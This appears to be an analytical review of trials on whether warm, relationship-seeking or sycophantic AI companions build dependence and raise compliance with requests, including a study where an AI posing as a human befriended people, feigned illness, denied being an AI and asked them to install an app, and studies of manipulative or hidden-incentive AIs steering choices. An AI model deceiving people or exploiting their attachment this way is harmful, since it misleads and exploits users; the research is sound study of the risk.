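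Talking about personal matters rather than politics raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, while a warm persona raised it by 2.7. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reliance score included having used the AI's information or advice that week, and a conversation about a marriage produces more advice to use than a debate about policy. Even so, the result matters to anyone who worries more about deference than affection, because people came to rely on the AI even when it didn't act like a friend. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. People whose AI had no memory still thought the warm versions remembered them better.

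Ratings can reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear, so the trial also measured behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, so the single-session figure would be about 28%. But people with warm versions were no more likely on average to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also did. The result is stronger evidence that repeated contact builds a bond than that warmth does.

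Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on emotional health or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that this gap reflects a missed benefit rather than a decline, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

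### Counting people instead of points

An average of 6 points could mean a small change in everyone or a large one in a few, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking of the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

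The 23% of participants who wanted the AI more but liked it less were counted regardless of how large the changes were, so someone whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone who was distraught. About 68% of participants wanted the AI more by the end and about 41% liked it less. If the two changes were independent, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual 23% is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together within individuals.

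The difference between groups is more informative, and the researchers express it as a number needed to harm. Epidemiologists use this for the number of people who must meet a risk for one additional person to suffer the outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

For every 23 people who had a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% of people with a cold one. Among people who had both a warm AI and personal topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with those who had a cold AI and politics, or roughly 27% against 18%. Personal topics alone also gave one additional case for every 23 people, so the combined effect is about the sum of the two and can be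 explained without supposing that they reinforce each other.

The evidence for the first of these figures is thin. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given 0.05, the usual threshold. The "harm" is also only a pattern of ratings. Dividing a company's user base by 23 gives an estimate of how many extra people would show that pattern, but doesn't show how many would hand over their savings.

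### Why other trials found less, or something else

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also ran a four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed, spoke with a neutral voice or spoke with an engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these variations had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who are already lonely or dependent also have more reason to keep using a chatbot.

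In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more also saw the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a causal mechanism. That is possible, but participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as human, and those who did may tend to report stronger effects of everything.

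Kirk's steering vector changed warmth and agreement together. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that helps separate the two. The team gave every version of its AI the same instructions on tone and varied only how it responded to people's views. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or did not talk to an AI at all.

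Agreement alone had an effect. Compared with the neutral group, participants in the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people as before. Both effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations.

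Effects of that size explain much of the disagreement between trials. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison will miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about three times in four. Kirk's 6 points would be about 0.2 standard deviations if answers to that question had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for this kind of scale. The Replika trial could therefore have missed an effect as large as those in the bigger trials. Its result rules out little more than a dramatic average change in people's social lives.

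Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the OpenAI and MIT result, because the study had 981 participants. The likelier reason is that its groups had similar experiences, since adding a pleasant voice to a chatbot changes less than turning a cold chatbot into one that claims to have feelings. The studies also measured different outcomes. Emotional dependence is more serious than sadness on a Friday afternoon, so a mild bond could cause that sadness without showing up on a questionnaire about dependence.

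Neither explanation covers some of the conflicting results. Kirk's participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, while Ibrahim's felt slightly more understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI. A shorter trial suggests a way to reconcile them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. Their ratings of closeness rose each day, whether or not the AI used personal information about them. Kirk's team first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week, about when the five-day trial ended, so closeness may rise for a few days and then decline. But Ibrahim's participants still felt increasingly understood in the third week. They used a different model, talked to it less often and discussed only their own problems, and any of these could explain the difference.

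| Trial | People | Contact | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five strengths, from cold to warm |
| OpenAI and MIT | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice; personal or impersonal topics |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | Neutral AI, challenging AI or no AI |
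| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days, 15–20 minutes a day | AI without personal information |

### Choices that change the answer

A one-week trial seems long enough to measure first impressions, since Kirk's participants had settled by then on whether the AI was more like a tool or a friend. It is too short to measure separation distress, which was still rising in the fourth week. Even a four-week trial gives participants little exposure. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which a devoted user of a companion app could exceed in an evening.

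Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The survey did not randomly assign people to use the service, so it could not separate the service's effect from the kind of person who keeps using it. A year-long trial would face similar losses unless it paid people well to stay.

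Paying participants keeps most of them in a trial. Among Kirk's participants who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end. About 10% of those who started the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues dropped out, as did about 16% of those who talked to an AI in Ibrahim's trial. None of the three trials found a significant difference in dropout between the groups it compared. Even with equal dropout, the results can be biased if bored people leave one group and upset people leave another. Suppose that 9% of each group is missing, and that those missing from the warm group would have scored 50 points higher on sadness than those missing from the cold group. Including them would raise the measured gap by about 4.5 points, which is most of Kirk's 6-point effect. A more believable difference of 10 points would raise it by less than one point.

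Paying participants also makes it harder to tell whether they want to keep talking to the AI. Returning to a companion app every evening is one of the best signs that someone wants to use it, but a trial participant may return because they are paid £12 an hour.

What a trial measures depends on which groups it compares. Kirk's 6 points are the gap between warm and cold versions, and very few people use a deliberately cold AI. The gap between a companion and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller, since ordinary assistants are already fairly warm. In the terms of the imagined experiment on savings, comparing the warm and cold versions estimates *r* − *i*, what relationship-seeking adds to impersonal contact. It cannot give *i* − *n*, the effect of familiarity alone. The single-session group comes close to supplying *n*, but its members joined a separate study. Future researchers could fix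 this at little extra cost by randomly assigning participants to either one session or a month of sessions.

Comparing Replika with word games measures what Replika does beyond filling ten minutes a day with something mildly enjoyable. A control group with no task leaves more unexplained. If people who discuss their dilemmas with an AI end up different from people who do nothing, the cause might be the AI or three weeks of thinking about their dilemmas. Ibrahim's main results avoid this problem because they compare two kinds of AI.

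Participants in all of these trials knew that they were talking to software. Researchers usually withheld which version a person had, but Akbulut and colleagues revealed this afterwards and let people delete their data. This openness makes the trials acceptable, but it limits what we can learn from them about romance fraud, where the victim believes the admirer is human. It also makes the purpose of a trial easier to guess. People who have to rate their sadness every Friday will work out that the researchers expect them to be sad, especially if their AI has just said how much it enjoyed the week.

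Deciding whom to exclude is harder, because the responses of the people most at risk matter most. Kirk, Ibrahim, Guingrich and Akbulut all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A sample that resembles the general population contains few people in crisis, and people in crisis may not sign up for a month of daily tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects among participants with weaker social networks, a rough proxy for loneliness, or among those with more trust in AI advice. This is mild evidence against the idea that lonelier people respond more strongly, but the study could have missed a moderate difference, because detecting a difference in effect between groups takes many more participants than detecting the effect itself.

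Safeguards also limit what a trial can measure. In a pilot for the five-day study, the researchers noticed that the model was heightening the emotion in conversations, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. They were right to do so, but a company might keep that behaviour in a commercial product if it held people's attention.

Researchers also need to plan carefully how the trial ends. Among people with the coldest version of Kirk's AI, 16% felt worse after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions. Perhaps a cold farewell feels like a rejection. The team took its last measurements on the final day of contact, so it can't tell how long the feeling lasted. A follow-up some weeks later would help. Researchers could also tell a random half of participants at the outset that they can keep the AI afterwards, to separate the effects of a growing bond from the shock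 of losing it.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

A published summary of the talk by Gausen describes these results as "addiction-like patterns", in which people seek AI companionship more while enjoying it less. Kirk's averages give this description some support, but the trial is a poor test of addiction. Addicted people lose control over how much they use something and continue despite harm. Kirk's participants had a fixed number of short conversations, so they could not lose control over their use, and the trial found no average harm from warmth.

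Kirk and colleagues are cautious about describing attachment to an AI as addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas their warmest AI produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. They think displacement may be a better description, meaning that time with an AI crowds out healthier activities. De Freitas reports that a follow-up four weeks after the Replika trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. Few people would call word games a public health problem, so a habit on its own is weak evidence of addiction.

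The case for describing the bond as attachment is stronger, though incomplete. Of the four markers in attachment theory, the trials measured distress at separation directly. To measure reliance, Kirk asked whether people wished they could take their problems to the AI between sessions, which is close to the idea of a safe haven. Nobody tested for a secure base. The trials therefore fit the cautious verdict of the review led by Impram and Szabo. They do not refute De Freitas, since his claim concerns people who have used companion apps by choice, often for far longer than a month.

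The label for the bond matters to an estimate because it affects which other evidence people use. Anyone who calls the bond an addiction may borrow figures from gambling, where people do lose their savings. Those figures would be far too high if the bond is closer to a mild friendship. The trials measured separation distress after a few weeks of short conversations, so that description is more accurate than either label, though clumsier.

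### An AI that asks for nothing

In these trials, the AI never used the bond to get participants to give up something valuable. Kirk's political versions argued for policies, and Ibrahim's participants discussed questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI said more firmly that they would act on its advice. But a sycophantic AI mostly supports what the person already wants to do, so following its advice is very different from sending money because it asked. The trials therefore don't test link 3 and give only weak evidence about link 2.

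The largest trial of what people do with an AI's personal advice did not involve a relationship with the AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the advice groups said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Giving the AI personal details about the participant raised the figure from 74% to 78%. As in Kirk's trial, personal conversations brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over the alternative.

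People seemed almost as willing to follow the advice when the stakes were higher. More than 60% reported taking the suggested action even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Three features of the study weaken this evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign the stakes, which they note would be ethically very challenging. They relied on people's own accounts of what they had done. They also filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it, so the high-stakes suggestions were ones that a sensible friend might have made.

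The result is still useful as a baseline. For ordinary personal advice, *n*, the share of people who act with no earlier contact, appears to be around 76%, so a bond could add at most 24 percentage points. For a request to invest £8,000, *n* is presumably close to zero, so a bond could add far more. A small effect of a bond on everyday advice would therefore not show that its effect on costly requests is also small.

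## Testing whether trust leads people to comply

Link 2 is the claim that attachment or trust raises compliance. Among permitted studies of this link, the week-long study by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to the forbidden experiment. In it, an AI posing as a human befriended people and then made a request. Compliance was 46% with the AI and 18% with a human partner. This is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks and does not isolate the effect of trust.

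### Seven days of texting

Gressel's team recruited 36 volunteers from his university and networks connected to it. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study, but ten of the 32 withdrew. The remaining 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a degree. They believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. Each agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day per partner.

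One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, built on commercial language models, that remembered earlier conversations, texted informally at a human pace and wrote again when a conversation lapsed. Both followed a week-long plan based on romance fraudsters' playbooks. The AI began with topics like food and hobbies and became more personal over the week. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to evoke sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human partner also made a request on the seventh day, but for a puzzle app and under a different pretext.

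Participants then answered a survey about each partner. The researchers averaged several scales into an overall trust score, which was higher for the AI (p = 0.007). The AI had a clear lead on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which covers whether people felt able to confide in their partner, and on connection (p = 0.020), which includes whether talking to the partner made them feel less lonely. The overall score therefore partly reflects affection. The AI's lead was less certain on reliability (p = 0.076), which covers whether people expected their partner to keep promises. That expectation is arguably closer to what someone needs to believe before installing software on another person's word.

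### Why the ethics board allowed the deception

The board approved the study as minimal risk. It reasoned that people who message strangers online already can't be sure who is at the other end, that telling participants about the AI would have defeated the purpose of the study, and that no honest design was feasible. It also noted that participants would learn the truth immediately afterwards and could then delete their data.

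Whether the third reason holds depends on the research question. An honest design could test whether people comply with an AI when they know it is one, as with a companion app, but not when they take it for a person, as in romance fraud. The study was about fraud, so the board was right on this point. The first reason slightly understates the risk, because few strangers online use a fraudster's methods, but a week of platonic texting probably carries little risk anyway.

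The protections were more thorough than in most studies of AI persuasion. The team screened participants beforehand and used software to scan the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the messages twice a day. After a moderately worrying event, the team would have paused both chats and made a phone call the same day. After a serious one, they would have withdrawn the participant and made a referral to counselling, but neither kind of event occurred.

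The AI also denied being an AI. When one participant asked whether their partner was using AI to write his replies, the AI said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. This lie kept suspicious people in the study, but it is the hardest part of the protocol to defend because the Belmont Report requires truthful answers to direct questions. After the debriefing, the same participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues report no later check on how participants felt, so we don't know whether the disappointment lasted.

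### Ten people against four

The paper reports only percentages, but they correspond to ten and four of the 22 participants, a difference of six people between the partners.

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant without giving a p-value. Calculating one requires knowing how many participants complied with both partners, which they don't report. Everyone received both requests, so a person who agreed to both, or refused both, provides no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, therefore counts only the people who agreed to exactly one request. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those people would be as likely to have agreed to the human's request as to the AI's.

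Suppose that two people complied with both partners. Then eight complied only with the AI and two only with the human. The probability that ten coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.109

Here 1, 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads, and 1,024 is the number of possible sequences of ten tosses. The same calculation for every possible overlap gives:

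| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | With neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.180 |

The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If the two decisions were unrelated, that would happen about 3 times in 100. The real probability is probably higher, because obliging people tend to say yes to whoever asks. But participants who had already been asked to install one app that day might have been wary of a second request.

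The size of the effect is just as uncertain. The observed gap is 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 9 to 46 points at the greatest overlap and −4 to 59 with none. The data therefore fit a huge advantage for the AI and, unless the overlap was large, no advantage. The team could narrow this down by publishing the size of the overlap.

News coverage omitted most of this uncertainty. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported that AI was 2.5 times as effective as humans "trying the same thing". That ratio is just ten divided by four, and the humans were not trying the same thing.

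### What else differed between the partners

The most obvious problem is that the AI and the human partners asked participants to install different apps, and some people who would try a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. The AI also presented its app as something it had worked on, which made installing it a personal favour, and it had prepared participants for the request two days earlier. Gressel and colleagues do not say whether the human partners prepared their requests in the same way. Having the AI and the human partners swap apps for half of the participants would have controlled for the difference between the apps, with no drawback.

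The participants also talked to the AI much more than to the human, typically sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI restarted conversations and could answer late at night, whereas the human partners texted as part of their regular jobs. This attentiveness is a real advantage of AI, and a fraudster would benefit from it. But it means the experiment compared different amounts of contact as well as an AI with a human.

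The human partners also had only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a real fraudster's months of practice, so the AI's lead over a professional would probably be smaller. The researchers also don't report how many human partners took part. If there were only three or four, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the compliance rate noticeably.

Other features of the design could have affected compliance with both partners. Participants read in their instructions that their partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. A request from someone the researchers vouch for is very different from one from a stranger on a dating site. The instructions also banned links, yet the AI's request included one. Some participants may have thought that installing the app was one of the study's tasks and done it for the researchers rather than for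 their partner.

It is also unclear how well the disguise worked. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues think participants were reinterpreting, in hindsight, oddities they had overlooked or excused at the time. That is plausible, and participants who admitted to doubts during the week said they had mostly dismissed them. But the researchers surveyed participants about AI only after the revelation, so they couldn't distinguish hindsight from suspicions held for days. If several participants suspected a partner was an AI, part of the 46% is compliance with a suspected AI.

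### Who took part and who left

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left early, a much higher rate than in the open trials that lasted several weeks. Everyone had both partners, and anyone who withdrew left both, so uneven dropout between groups can't explain the result. Counting all ten as refusing both requests lowers the compliance rates to 31% and 13% and leaves the p-values in the table unchanged.

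The gap disappears, however, if six of the ten would have complied only with the human. This is unlikely, but dropout could still have favoured the AI slightly. Gressel and colleagues write that people withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, and elsewhere that they lacked time or interest. But the study was of a week of conversations, so losing interest in them is related to it. People who found the AI tedious may have been more likely to leave, which would have left a group that it suited better.

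Almost all participants came from a university network. Gressel and colleagues argue that such people are more digitally literate than the usual victims, so the danger to vulnerable people may be greater than the result suggests. They may be right about literacy, but the study team's backing and the app's harmlessness would raise compliance. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz consider an experiment accurate if one can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack. The 46% figure doesn't meet this standard, and we can't even use it as a bound, because it has biases in both directions and nobody knows which is larger.

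### Why trust may not be the cause

Suppose a stranger could have persuaded 45% of these participants to review a productivity app and 18% to install a puzzle app. Gressel's team would then have seen the same results, even though the week of conversation added nothing to compliance. The AI might still have earned more trust by being attentive. In that case, higher trust and higher compliance would have gone together without either affecting the other.

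Another difficulty is that participants rated their partners after receiving the requests, so compliance could have raised trust. People may think better of someone they have just done a favour for, or rate a partner lower because they felt pestered.

Research on doctors has the same problem. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies of whether patients who trust their clinician have better health. Such associations don't show that trust improves health, because patients who recover have good reason to trust whoever treated them. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* avoids this problem by combining 13 randomised trials in which researchers changed the relationship. The average effect on health was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, though effects in individual trials ranged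 from −0.23 to 0.66. The review excluded studies whose outcome was whether patients followed their treatment, so it doesn't directly estimate link 2. A better relationship could make patients much more likely to comply even if it improved their health only slightly.

Gressel and colleagues could learn a little more from their existing data by checking whether the people who trusted the AI much more than the human were also the ones who complied only with the AI. A strong overlap would make trust a more credible explanation, but something else, such as how much each person enjoyed chatting, could still have raised both trust and compliance.

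### Earlier research on rapport and requests

Psychologists and security researchers studied link 2 between humans long before chatbots were good enough to matter. Unlike the seven-day study, their experiments keep the request the same while the relationship changes.

In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent students at Indiana University an email directing them to a website that asked for their university password. For 487 students, the email appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from social networking sites. Another 94 received the same message from a stranger with a university address. In the friend group, 349 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) in the stranger group, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

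The site checked the passwords without storing them, so the students lost nothing. The university's board still required a full review before it waived consent. After the debriefing, some students called for the researchers to be fired or prosecuted. But of the 1,731 people involved, including the friends whose names the researchers had used, only 30 made a formal complaint.

The study is good evidence that people are less cautious with a friend, even when the request exposes something valuable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the students already knew these friends and could find them on campus. An AI partner someone started talking to a week ago has not earned the same trust. The friend's name also made the email look authentic, so some students may have believed it without feeling any loyalty to the sender.

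Much weaker connections can also increase compliance. In an experiment in *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, participants picked adjectives that described them and learned that another person had picked either similar or different ones. That person then met them in a corridor, apparently by chance, and asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of feedback. Of those who believed they were similar, 77% agreed, compared with 60% in a neutral group and 43% of those who believed they were different. If an effect produced in a few minutes carries over to AI, much of rapport's effect on compliance might appear on the first day, and six more weeks of conversation might add less than expected.

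A long relationship could also make someone more likely to comply through repeated small requests, even without affection. In the foot-in-the-door effect, someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The textbook chapter *Compliance* describes a 2003 study by Burger and Caldwell in which 32% of participants volunteered to spend a Saturday afternoon sorting food donations, compared with 51% among people who had first signed a petition about homelessness. A chatbot that asks for a photo on Monday and a small favour on Thursday might benefit from the same effect.

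*Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* notes that studies have not consistently replicated this well-known effect. It also lists conditions that matter, including that people feel free to refuse the first request and have no outside reason, such as payment, to agree. Participants paid to chat every day do have an outside reason, so a paid trial might underestimate the effect of repeated requests in a voluntary relationship.

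These studies make it likely that link 2 holds for small favours between people. We can't use them to predict the size of the effect for an AI, since the gains in compliance range from 17 percentage points for a shared taste in adjectives to 56 for a real friend's name. They also don't show whether compliance keeps growing with the length of the relationship, which is the central claim about long-horizon persuasion.

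### A better experiment within the rules

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-day experiment with people. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) studied AI romance fraud in a simulated online environment and found that open models of moderate size could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%, while the safeguards of leading commercial models held up. The lower cost suggests that more attempts are likely, but the study didn't test whether trust makes real people comply.

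An improved experiment would randomise how long participants have known the AI partner that makes the request. Everyone would text with AI partners for three weeks and change partners once. Participants would be randomly assigned to change after the first day, after two weeks or on the last day. On the last day, their current partner would ask them to install the same harmless app, in one fixed message with no further persuasion. Participants would have known that partner for almost three weeks, one week or a few minutes. Everyone would have texted about the same amount, so a difference in compliance would come from the relationship with that partner.

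People who change partners on the last day might resent the newcomer, which would exaggerate the effect of a long relationship. To check for this, a fourth group could text nobody for three weeks and then receive the request from a stranger. If this group complies at the same rate as the people who changed partners, resentment is probably not a serious problem. Ibrahim and colleagues have already run a three-week trial with a group that had no contact with an AI, so this design is practical.

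The researchers could also randomise whether the partner is warm or impersonal, as Kirk and colleagues did. This would separate the effect of affection from that of familiarity. They should measure trust before the request, though questions about trust might put people on their guard. Asking only a random half of each group beforehand would show whether the questions have this effect. Even then, a long relationship might lead people to comply out of habit or a sense of obligation instead of trust. That uncertainty is acceptable when estimating the danger of long-term persuasion, because the estimate requires only the total effect of the relationship.

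Such a trial would have to be much larger than Gressel's. About 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as that between 46% and 18%. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, a more cautious guess, researchers would need roughly 290 people per group, or nearly 1,200 across all four groups. Kirk's trial had more participants than that and ran for longer.

The easiest version to approve, which would be informative about companion apps, would tell participants from the start that their partners are AI and hide only the reason for the request. Having the AI pose as a person would be more relevant to fraud but harder to approve. Either version should avoid presenting the partner as a member of the research team, so that people who comply are not just obeying the researchers.

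Participants in both versions should also be told at the start how to turn down a request. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* reports that people felt freer to refuse when they were told how to do it than when they were told only that they had the right. Any effect on compliance rates was too small for the experiments to establish. This safeguard could therefore protect participants without distorting the measurement, and fewer of those who agreed would have done so only because refusing felt awkward.

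## Measuring small costs in place of large ones

Even an improved trial of trust would end with a request to install a harmless app. Researchers studying link 3, the claim that compliance extends to costly requests, also ask for something small, such as a signature or part of a £1 bonus. AI is now good at obtaining small things. This is evidence that AI could obtain people's savings only if the small act is a valid stand-in for the large one.

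### When a stand-in outcome is valid

A stand-in outcome is valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome of interest. Doctors rely on this when they judge a drug by patients' blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes.

Even if two outcomes go together in individuals, a chatbot that changes one may not change the other. People who sign a charity's petition probably also give it more money, because they care about the cause. But a chatbot could double the number of signatures by making the petition seem urgent and leave donations unchanged. To find out whether signatures are a useful guide to donations, researchers need to test several chatbots and see whether the ones that add the most signatures also add the most donations.

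A stand-in might also correctly show which of two chatbots is more persuasive without showing how much money either could extract, which is what an estimate of risk needs. Nobody can check whether a stand-in predicts serious losses, because the check would require causing them. The best substitute is to test whether the effects found for very small sacrifices persist for slightly larger ones.

The usual stand-ins, from weakest to strongest, are these:

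| Stand-in outcome | What the participant gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Nothing | Agreeing is free |
| Petition | A few minutes, a name and an email address | Many signers already agreed with the cause |
| Part of a study bonus | Usually less than £4 | The money is a windfall |
| Purchase | The price | The buyer gets something in return |
| Recurring commitment | Repeated payments until the person cancels | A trial would take months |

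How well a substitute measure works also depends on the harm being studied. A £10 monthly subscription is a poor substitute for the losses in a romance fraud, but it is the actual harm when a companion app profits from attached users. None of the experiments described below measured a recurring commitment, although it may be the easiest of the real harms to study openly.

### Harmful choices in imagined situations

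Stated intentions are weak evidence, but researchers can collect them for options that no ethics board would let them actually offer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

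An AI with a hidden incentive moved people towards a harmful option in 42% of the emotional cases, compared with 13% for a neutral AI. In the financial cases, the gap was either 27 or 33 percentage points; the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. Teaching established psychological tactics to the AI made no significant difference.

Sabour's team excluded people whose health might have made them vulnerable to distress, and explained the best choices to everyone afterwards. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody spent any money. Someone who picks a bad product in a hypothetical scenario might, before paying for it in real life, read the reviews or remember that the rent is due. People do still consider cost when the money is hypothetical. *Altruism costs* reports an experiment in which people were less willing to donate 600 Swedish kronor than 50, whether the money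 was real or hypothetical. Sabour's trial is therefore decent evidence that an AI can mislead people about which option is better, but much weaker evidence that they would pay for the worse one.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The most direct test of a small sacrifice as a stand-in for a large one comes from politics. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive the campaign's emails. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7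 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral subject.

The first experiment used 15 versions of the AI, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. The researchers found no sign that the versions or strategies that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions and 0.18 across the eight strategies, where 1 would mean that one effect perfectly predicted the other.

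These correlations alone are weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. With only 15 versions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight strategies it is even wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which would hide a correlation if there were one.

Two other findings make the separation between attitudes and signing more believable. Across the 15 versions, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others.

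The likely explanation is that the AI changed the attitudes of one group and the behaviour of another. It shifted attitudes most among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing most among those who did. Similarly, a fraudster doesn't need to change the mind of a man who already hopes to make his savings grow, only to get him to act on that hope. A study that measured only attitudes could miss the danger to him.

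In the first experiment, participants could also give part of a study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised these gifts by an average of £0.08, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus. It also led people to click about two more times, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, although that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. These effects look small beside the effect on signatures, but the AI was only trying to win signatures, and one that asked for money might have received more.

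### Real bonuses and invented funds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind included requests for money in their experiments on manipulation. Their 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two thirds discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and the rest read cards that also favored one side.

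Everyone could then use real bonus money. In the policy experiments, British participants could donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaigning charity that shared their final view. In the finance experiments, they could keep an extra £1 or invest it in the strategy they had just chosen. In the health experiments, they could exchange part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and participants had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look them up.

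The table compares people whose AI had instructions to use manipulative tactics with people who read the cards. The figures for changing sides cover only participants who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Subject | Changed sides: AI | Changed sides: cards | Committed money: AI | Committed money: cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 65% | 35% | 62% | 52% |
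| Health | 55% | 46% | 11% | 10% |

In all three domains, the AI changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money, and its effect on money was statistically clear only in finance. There, 60% of people invested with an AI that had the same goal but no instructions to manipulate, almost as many as with the manipulative AI.

The increase of ten percentage points in people risking money on an AI's advice is less alarming than it sounds, because the bet was a reasonable one. The £1 could double or halve, so participants could gain twice as much as they could lose. For some of them, the AI recommended the safer of the two funds. The outcome also counted people who invested in whatever strategy they had settled on, so a conversation might have raised the figure just by making them more confident. Akbulut and colleagues similarly suggest that talking helped people engage with the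 details more than reading cards did.

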